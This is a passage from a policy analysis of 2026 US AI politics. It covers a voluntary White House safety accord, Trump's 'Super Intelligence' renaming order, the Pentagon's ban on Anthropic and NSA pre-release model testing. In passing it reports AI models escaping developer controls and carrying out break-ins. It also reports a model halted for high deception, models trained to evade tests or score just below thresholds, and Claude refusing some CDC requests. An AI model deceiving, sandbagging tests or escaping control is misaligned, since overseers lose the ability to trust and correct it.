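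The loyalty test shows no sign of partisan capture here. Amodei, whom Basu described as a "MAGA bogeyman", took part and signed on the same terms as everyone else. Industry capture is a more plausible worry because the companies wrote so few obligations for themselves, though that alone does not prove it.

Democrats attacked the whole approach. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Earlier that day, before the White House released the Accord, Warner had gone to the Senate floor to seek a vote on a bill with enforceable standards, but the Republican Ted Cruz blocked it. Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of the bill, asked whether companies preparing for the largest stock-market launches in history would put safety ahead of shareholder profit, which would be an equally good question under a Democratic president.

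Senator Mark Warner wanted regulation under both Biden and Trump. When Biden announced companies' commitments in 2023, Warner called them a step in the right direction but said "we need more than industry commitments" (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Statement of U.S. Sen. Mark R. Warner on White House Action*, 2023). Anyone who praised Biden's pledge and condemns Trump's should be able to name a difference between them other than the president. They could reasonably point out that Biden offered his pledge as a step towards regulation, while Trump has promised not to restrict AI. They could also point out that the models are far more capable now, and that several have already escaped their developers' controls.

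### What the signatories have done since

Very little that the companies have done can be traced to the Accord. OpenAI did stop work on a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it showed high levels of deception, but that was just before the signing. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the six companies already followed several of the practices they were promising to adopt.

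Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced that outside assessors will work inside their companies, a step towards the audits they promised. The Accord may not have caused this, because Amodei had proposed embedded experts in an essay written before the lunch. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee on AI safety, but didn't explain what it would do. The Accord sets no deadlines and doesn't require its signatories to report progress, so the public may not find out if Meta or xAI never hires an auditor.

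### Do companies keep their promises?

The best evidence concerns the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models or runs a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for proof only in what the 16 companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, about three-quarters. The whole team settled the rest.

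The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45.

Companies scored best on promises that required little of them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, but many don't make such models and had nothing to label. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights. (Wang and colleagues give the average for weights as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results; the individual company scores they report fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information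 with the government, through their agreements with the AI Safety Institute.

A company that scored zero on a promise published no adequate proof of keeping it, but may have kept it anyway. Only one of the eight commitments included public reporting, and the companies have good reason to keep quiet about how they guard their model weights. Some high scores are also generous. Meta earned its point for child protection by partnering with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

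The pledge's effect is hard to judge because nobody knows what the companies would have done without it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored well because the commitments fit their business practices better, in which case signing may have changed very little. They also cite Heikkilä (2024), who, writing for MIT Technology Review, asked the first seven signatories about their progress. Six replied, and Heikkilä found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information or reporting to the public.

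Still, up to seventeen months after the companies made their promises at the White House, outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges include public verification, for instance a report six months after signing. The Accord came a year later and has no provision for public verification.

### The case for voluntary promises

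Supporters of voluntary promises can fairly point to their speed. Sacks said the Accord was far better than waiting years for an international agreement, and Sanger, who is otherwise sceptical, thinks he is right about the wait. Biden's officials needed about 18 months to get China to agree to a single sentence declaring that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But a quick promise is worth less when the companies already do most of what they promise.

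Promises also let companies try different methods before a legislature settles on one. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, told reporters on the day of the Accord that he doubted one meeting could solve AI regulation. He wanted the industry to work out what rules it could operate under, which might lead to some form of certification. This order makes sense if the later steps happen. No one can say with confidence that binding rules would do better, because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, most AI rules, voluntary or binding, are too new to have produced much evidence.

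Some evidence suggests that promises can shape norms. Four of the companies that signed in July 2023 founded an industry association that month, the Frontier Model Forum, which has since published guidance on keeping such commitments. Its six members averaged 74 per cent in the study, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. But the members are among the richest AI developers and can afford large safety teams, so the forum may explain only part of the difference.

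Some promises have become legal duties. The companies promised in July 2023 to test their models for dangerous abilities. That October, Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report their test results. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that officials had recognised from the start that voluntary pledges "alone would not be enough". Trump ended the reporting duty on his first day in office, but the voluntary promise remained.

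At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which centred on written frameworks for managing the risks of their most powerful models. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish such a framework. Leading companies had already said they would do this, which probably made the law easier to write and harder for those companies to oppose. No president can revoke the law alone, although Congress could preempt it.

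Congress could turn the Accord into law in the same way. Legislators would have to decide which models it covers, how good the controls must be, who may audit them and what a company pays if it fails, all of which Trump and the six companies left out.

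## How do governing factions claim a technology programme as their own?

The Accord of 29 September 2026 let Trump take credit for what six companies had promised. The same day, he signed Executive Order 14434, which replaced "AI" with his own term, "Super Intelligence" (SI), in every agency's documents, including those about work that began before he took office.

This is credit claiming, an idea David Mayhew introduced in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), a study of how the wish for re-election shapes what members of Congress do. Mayhew noticed that the claim has to be believable. One legislator among 535 can't plausibly take credit for national prosperity, so members prefer to claim small things they might have arranged alone, such as a grant for a local bridge. Presidents can claim much bigger things because voters tend to hold them responsible for whatever the government does.

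Credit doesn't depend much on the size of the achievement. In *How Words and Money Cultivate a Personal Vote* (2012), Grimmer, Messing and Westwood found that constituents responded more to the number of a legislator's announcements than to the amount of money announced. If the same is true of presidents, a new name or task force could earn nearly as much credit as an expensive programme.

### Names, founding stories and blame

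Governing factions usually claim a programme by naming it, telling a story about its founding, holding ceremonies, appointing loyalists and blaming the previous government. Both major parties in the United States do this. Under Biden, signs at road and bridge projects credited the president's infrastructure law, although some Republicans had voted for it.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, went further in December 2025 by proposing the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, whose first five letters stand for "The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance". The bill, which Congress has not enacted, would displace some state AI laws and give AI developers a legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users. A Democrat who wanted that duty would have to vote for a bill named after Trump, and Cohen's welfare experiment suggests that such a label can matter more to partisans than the policy's content.

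Trump gave the Genesis Mission a founding story as well as a name when he launched it in November 2025 to speed up scientific research. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025), the Energy Department is in charge of joining the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one system, which AI agents would use to test hypotheses and automate research. In the order launching the mission (Federal Register, 2025), Trump compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

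Trump acknowledged in the same order that the data came from decades of federal investment. The Energy Department had also proposed a similar programme, called FASST, under Biden in 2024, but Congress never authorised it. Trump can therefore fairly claim to have started what Biden's officials had only planned, but not to have come up with the idea. The Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organisations in December 2025, so the mission had moved beyond an announcement, though the agreements don't show that it had produced scientific results.

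Trump blames his predecessor even in legal documents. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order against state AI laws, he describes what he revoked as "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls him the most "forward leaning" president on innovation in American history and lists the end of Biden's "overreaching and harmful" AI policies first among his achievements.

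### What Executive Order 14434 requires

In the renaming order, which Hindustan Times printed in full, Trump directed executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Agencies do not have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants. Trump also wrote that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting", but he did not explain how officials should handle cases such as a citizen's letter about AI.

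The order binds nobody outside the executive branch and has no penalties, as Arnold & Porter pointed out. Some agencies have enforced it strictly. The Navy gave commanders 30 days to check their public releases, internal websites and presentations for the old terms, according to *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications*. The Food and Drug Administration adopted the new term in November but told companies they had no new obligations when submitting information.

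For now, the term SI keeps the statutory meaning of AI, which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* describes as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. Trump justified the new name by what "today's frontier systems" can do, but under this definition it also applies to much simpler software, such as spam filters.

This may change. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence that reflects the abilities of frontier systems. Kratsios also had to advise whether the new definition should replace the definition of AI and which other statutes would need amending. No draft had become public by early December, but Trump did not require Kratsios to publish one, so he may have delivered it privately.

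The definition matters more than the name because existing laws rely on it. If Congress adopted a definition that covered only the most capable models, laws that now apply to hiring software might no longer do so unless Congress also amended them. But Kratsios can only propose wording, and Democrats will soon control both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

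Trump explained the name mostly by how it sounds. He told the United Nations on 22 September that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake" and that SI "sounds much better", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Three days earlier he had asked his followers to choose between Superior, Extreme and Supreme Intelligence. He seems to have wanted a more attractive name and found the technical argument for it later. AI had an image problem. Hindustan Times cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

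### Who uses the new name?

On 8 October, Trump posted that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". Stanciuc (2026) observed in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’* that he did not say what would happen to them. By then Elon Musk had said his company's AI unit, SpaceXAI, would become SpaceXSI, and Jeff Bezos had told Fox News he liked "SI" because "artificial" was unflattering.

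Both men have companies that sell to the federal government, and using the name is an easy way to show goodwill. They may also like it because it makes their products sound impressive. Nobody has shown that a company won or lost a contract over what it calls AI, so no known case meets the loyalty test yet.

Trump came closer to a threat on 28 November, after the Fox News host Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial". He wrote that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would "soon be making that term mandatory", referring to "super intelligence". The SEC regulates securities markets, so it has some influence over how listed companies describe themselves to investors but none over a news anchor's vocabulary. SEC staff could issue guidance or question companies that kept the old term, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use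 of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). A binding rule would probably need formal rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it under the First Amendment as compelled speech. The SEC had announced no such rule by 29 November.

Many conservatives refused to use Trump's term for AI. Bream said "AI" again on her next programme and told a Republican senator that "the questions are still the same" whatever people call it. IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'* reported that Brit Hume, Fox's chief political analyst, defended her and that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former Republican congresswoman, wrote "Artificial Intelligence" five times in one post. The conservative commentator Daniel Horowitz warned that two more years of this would cost Republicans every state. The Daily Beast's *Confused Trump Tells Fox Host Feds Are Watching Her Words* quoted a post in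 which Trump complained that Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal* "never use" his term.

Trump's opponents made the old term a sign of loyalty too. On 30 September, Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, signed Executive Order N-10-26, which requires state agencies to keep using the term "Artificial Intelligence". In the order's text, included in Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged*, Newsom accused Washington of an "impotent and craven failure to take action" on AI's risks. He also claimed that no state had done more than California to make AI safe, and ordered "widespread publicity" for the document. His order did no more for safety than Trump's did. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman who opposes Trump, also applied a loyalty test, which is a poor way to judge what someone says about AI. He said he would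 "immediately disregard" anything from a person who backed the new term, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*.

So far, whether someone uses the name shows how close they are to Trump better than it shows which party they support. Federal officials have to use it and some executives choose to, but much of the conservative press won't. In November, House members from both parties kept "AI" in the title of their new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran as a co-chair.

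### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead it. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

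The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the force's charter as *The Wall Street Journal* described it, said that members would also review how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents. They are to recommend improvements "under existing authorities", meaning without new laws. Trump announced no budget for the force and gave it no power to regulate.

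A president needs people he trusts to coordinate his departments, so a list of loyal officials proves little. These officials also run agencies that could act on what they find. But everyone on the list works or has worked for Trump, who told the United Nations in September that warnings about AI were overblown. If the force concludes that he was wrong, its members will have to tell him themselves, and the announcement doesn't require them to tell the public.

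The Justice Department announced a separate Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reported that Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss lead it under Attorney General Todd Blanche. Their job is to protect American AI from foreign states, organised crime and fraud, in cooperation with Clayton. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* mistakenly gave Clayton's force the Justice Department's title.

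### When "superintelligence" means any AI

Researchers already used the word "superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised as a term for an intellect that greatly surpasses humans in almost every area. Safety researchers need a word for such a system because it could pose dangers that ordinary software does not, above all loss of control.

Both meanings of "superintelligence" were in use on 23 September, when Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covered a bill by two leading progressives to outlaw superintelligence in roughly Bostrom's sense. The same day, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". He may have intended both meanings. A delegate who knew only the technical one would have heard him reject international control of machines more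 capable than people, while someone who had followed Trump's speech the day before would have heard him reject international control of AI in general.

The confusion could harm safety work. If the government calls a chatbot that drafts emails "Super Intelligence", a warning that superintelligence might escape human control sounds silly to people who have used the chatbot all year without trouble, and a law against building superintelligence sounds like a law against chatbots. Federal rules may also become harder to find. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* warned companies that a document that never mentions AI may be using the new name. Lawyers at Wiley wrote in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* that federal language may drift away from the terms in state laws and international standards.

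The damage has probably been small so far. Few people outside the government have adopted the term, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still used "superintelligence" in December for AI that exceeds human intelligence. Nobody has tested whether the new name changes how worried voters are.

The order is defensible. Elected governments promote technologies they believe in, and a president may decide how his own departments talk. "Artificial intelligence" was itself a hopeful name when four researchers used it in a 1955 funding proposal, long before it fitted any machine. AI has also improved so much that a grander word is less of an exaggeration than it would have been two years ago. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* reports that Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, still thinks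 the grander word overstates what current systems can do.

This defence covers what the government says about AI in its own name, but not making private companies say the same, which Trump said the SEC would do. It is also weaker for agencies that have to assess the technology. The federal testing centre now has the promotional term in its title, and its staff have to judge whether a "Super Intelligence" is dangerous.

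### Apollo under three presidents

A party can claim a programme without ruining it. John F. Kennedy, a Democrat, asked Congress in May 1961 to put a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. The space agency NASA was founded in 1958 under Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, and had already chosen the name Apollo. After Kennedy's death, President Lyndon Johnson, another Democrat, named the launch centre in Florida after him. Richard Nixon, a Republican, had been president for six months when astronauts landed in July 1969, and the plaque they left on the Moon bears his signature.

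Nixon had good reasons to let the programme finish. Astronauts had already orbited the Moon before he took office, so he could share the credit for a landing with little extra spending. He also kept on Thomas Paine, a Democrat who had been running NASA under Johnson. Support faded once the goal was met. NASA cancelled three planned landings in 1970 as its budget shrank, and the last crew left the Moon in December 1972.

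Apollo had an agency created by statute, annual funding from Congress, and a goal that anyone could check had been met. The Genesis Mission has some of the same support, because it relies on laboratories that Congress has funded for decades under both parties. The Super Intelligence Force rests on a presidential announcement, so the next president could quickly disband it.

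## Can a government use contracts and model testing to favour or punish AI companies?

A government can favour or punish AI companies through the models it buys, the suppliers it bans and the products it tests. Officials have the most freedom to do this where no statute sets the criteria. A company that lost a contract to a rival with the same safety record could show that it had met a pass mark set in law, but it would have no such proof if officials only had to decide whom they trusted. Its executives might then conclude that praising the president more would have helped them win the contract.

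Officials need some discretion because nobody can list in advance every way an AI model might fail in a war, and a careful buyer sometimes has to act on a suspicion. But discretion also lets an official act on a grudge, and outsiders rarely see enough to tell whether a decision was based on suspicion of the model or a grudge against the company.

### What counts as "unbiased"

In his July 2025 order against "woke AI", Trump told federal agencies to buy only large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) defines truth-seeking as being truthful and putting historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first. Ideological neutrality means developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological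 judgments into a model's answers, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

These are reasonable things to want from a chatbot, but they are hard to measure. Each agency judges its own suppliers, and the order sets no minimum score for models. In the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), Trump also singled out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies. Suppose someone asks two models why women earn less than men on average. One starts with discrimination and the other with choice of occupation. Both answers could be accurate, but an official looking for DEI would mark down only the first.

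The Office of Management and Budget had 120 days to write guidance, and agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures, according to Akin's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). In its December 2025 guidance, the office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts. It also told them to ask suppliers for documents, such as a model's usage policy, and for a way for users to report biased answers. Asking for documents leaves less room for favouritism than grading a model's politics would. But someone still has to decide whether a reported answer broke the contract. Under Trump's order, a supplier that loses a contract for such a breach must pay to have its model removed.

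Brookings contrasts Trump's order with the equity provisions in Biden's. Each president told agencies to guard against the bias that worried his own party. A fair test for Republicans who welcome Trump's order is whether they would accept the same text from a Democrat who named white nationalism as the ideology to avoid. But the order's wording can't show that any agency has favoured a company. To find out, someone would have to ask the same questions of the models that agencies bought and those they rejected.

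### The terms Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon left a much fuller record, because the company sued and the government had to produce its documents. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Pentagon's terms allowed it to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. While both bans were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. It then made an agreement with the company in July 2025 worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling as in its agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI.

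That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. An analyst can read one person's public posts, for example, but AI could read everyone's. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

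On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called his concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that meant military suppliers could not use Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts,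 such as payroll.

### The government's reasons

Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief who later joined the Super Intelligence Force, wrote the four-page official justification on 2 March, three days after the announcement. He argued that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations, that it could disable or alter Claude during one, and that its model was a "black box" that might contain hidden flaws. He also wrote that the risk had grown because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

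The government later pointed to two incidents. In one, in 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the more restricted commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

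In court, the government could not support the claim that Anthropic could disable Claude. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. That is possible in principle, because testers can miss behaviour that a developer has trained into a model. But the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on distrust of the company.

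### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate how a product works |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
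| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by 2–1 |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Free speech claim | Officials punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon acted on the company's refusal of terms, not its speech |

Lin first blocked the measures in March, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. In August she ruled that officials had also violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before they acted. She found that the designation did not fit section 3252, which Congress wrote to address covert sabotage, not open disagreement about a contract.

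The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from dealing with the company. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

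In the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic openly manipulates Claude's function when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

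Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and that it read ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority thought the two incidents made his fear reasonable, whereas Lin had found little in them to support it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malicious intent.

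The difference between the statutes explains much of the disagreement, and the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law. Biden appointed Lin and Trump appointed both judges in the majority, so either side could call the ruling it dislikes partisan, although a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, appointed Henderson.

The majority's reading gives officials a lot of discretion. All leading AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, so a defence secretary could make a similar case against any of them.

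The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by late November.

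### Retaliation or a genuine concern?

Anthropic's refusal to accept the terms the Pentagon wanted in all its AI contracts is enough to explain why the Pentagon wanted another supplier. A government that liked the company's politics might also have ended the contract. The wider ban is harder to explain this way, because the Treasury and the agency that regulates housing finance also dropped Claude, and neither does military work.

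Officials kept dealing with Anthropic, which they probably would not have done if they had truly feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force the company to keep supplying Claude, and Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say that they were "very close" to a deal. In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using it. This evidence is not conclusive, since a government may use a supplier it distrusts if that supplier has the best product.

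Comparing Anthropic with its rivals would help show whether the ban was political. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal around the time of the ban. In a leaked memo, Amodei reportedly told his staff that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater", and that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. The wording of the contracts would be better evidence, because Amodei, as Anthropic's chief executive, was not neutral. If Hegseth gave OpenAI enforceable limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that he had refused to give Anthropic, politics would be the most likely explanation. If OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, the Pentagon had a non-political reason to prefer it.

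A written warning about Anthropic from before the public quarrel would support the government's account, but the government's records contain none. Tests in which the Pentagon's version of Claude refused lawful military tasks would also support that account.

On the evidence so far, the government-wide ban fails the loyalty test. Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's ideology in their announcements, months after Sacks had accused the company of serving Democrats, and their measures went far beyond any military risk. The exclusion from Pentagon work is harder to judge, because it began with a demand that applied to every supplier. The officials may also have been punishing a critic, regardless of its party. Hegseth might have treated a conservative company the same way if it had embarrassed him.

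More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers asked what the measures meant for them, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Even a company that hasn't lost a contract could respond by keeping quiet about the next demand it thinks is unsafe.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The best argument for the Pentagon is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a weapon, but neither can remove Amodei. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

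This argument grows stronger as AI improves. If one company's model were far ahead of the rest and the armed forces depended on it, that company's terms of service would amount to military policy. A defence secretary would be right to look for another supplier before that happened.

But Amodei had agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and Lin agreed that the department could choose its suppliers. The democratic argument justifies ending the contract, but not trying to take away Anthropic's other customers. It also works best when elected officials have set the limits. If Congress wrote its own rules for autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, a supplier's objections would matter much less.

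### Thirty days with a new model

Trump gave officials another kind of discretion on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, which lobbying had delayed that spring. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets the director of the NSA decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Officials had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". Public release can come later still, so the government may see a model long before the public does.

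The tests that set the threshold are classified for good reason, since detailed cyber tests could help attackers and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but a company that can't see its rivals' results can't easily tell whether officials have treated it fairly. The tests also cover only cyber abilities, so biological weapons and loss of control are left to CAISI's separate agreements with developers.

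Trump ruled out any mandatory licence, and the order gives officials no power to stop a model's release. A voluntary system can still work as a licence if refusing to take part would hurt a company enough. For example, agencies could buy only from developers that take part, or officials could publicly blame a developer that stayed out when its model is later used in a hack. Few companies with government customers would then refuse to submit their models, even though no law would require them to.

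Officials also help choose the trusted partners that get early access to a covered model, which gives them a say over a developer's first customers. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the department fighting Anthropic in court also decides whether Anthropic's next model is covered. The order gives a developer no right to enforce in court if it thinks the decision is unfair, and the president can replace an NSA director who makes decisions he dislikes.

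None of this shows that officials have favoured anyone. The order sets the same terms for every developer, and it addresses a real danger, as the summer's break-ins by AI models soon showed. The government could make favouritism much easier to detect by publishing when each model arrived, how long officials kept it and whether they classed it as covered. Those facts would reveal little about the tests. Officials would then have to explain why, for example, a critic's models regularly waited thirty days while a supporter's models with similar abilities waited three.

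## Do voters divide by party over AI safety?

Republican and Democratic voters mostly agree that AI needs safety rules. They disagree about whether to trust the government with those rules, and since 2024 they have also begun to disagree about AI companies. Pollsters ask separately how worried people are about AI, because someone can be worried and still think regulation would make things worse. Headlines often mix these four subjects, so one poll seems to show a national consensus and the next a partisan split.

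Small gaps between the parties mean little. A poll of 1,000 people includes perhaps 400 supporters of each party, and sampling error alone can shift the gap between groups of that size by six points or more. Question wording can shift it further. We can be fairly sure that opinion has changed only where the same pollster asked the same question twice.

### Who is worried about AI?

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited in a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. Two years earlier, the share was 13 points higher among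 Republicans than among Democrats. Democrats' concern had already risen from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023, while Biden was president, so dislike of Trump can't explain the whole increase.

More recent polling shows a wider partisan gap over the pace of AI. In an autumn 2026 Associated Press-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But most people in both parties thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.

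The parties are also fairly close on the gravest risk. In July 2023, three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (2025), the political scientists Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues reported that 60 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans in their April 2025 survey believed AI will threaten the future of humanity. People agree more readily that something could happen than that it will, so the lower figures in 2025 don't show that concern had fallen.

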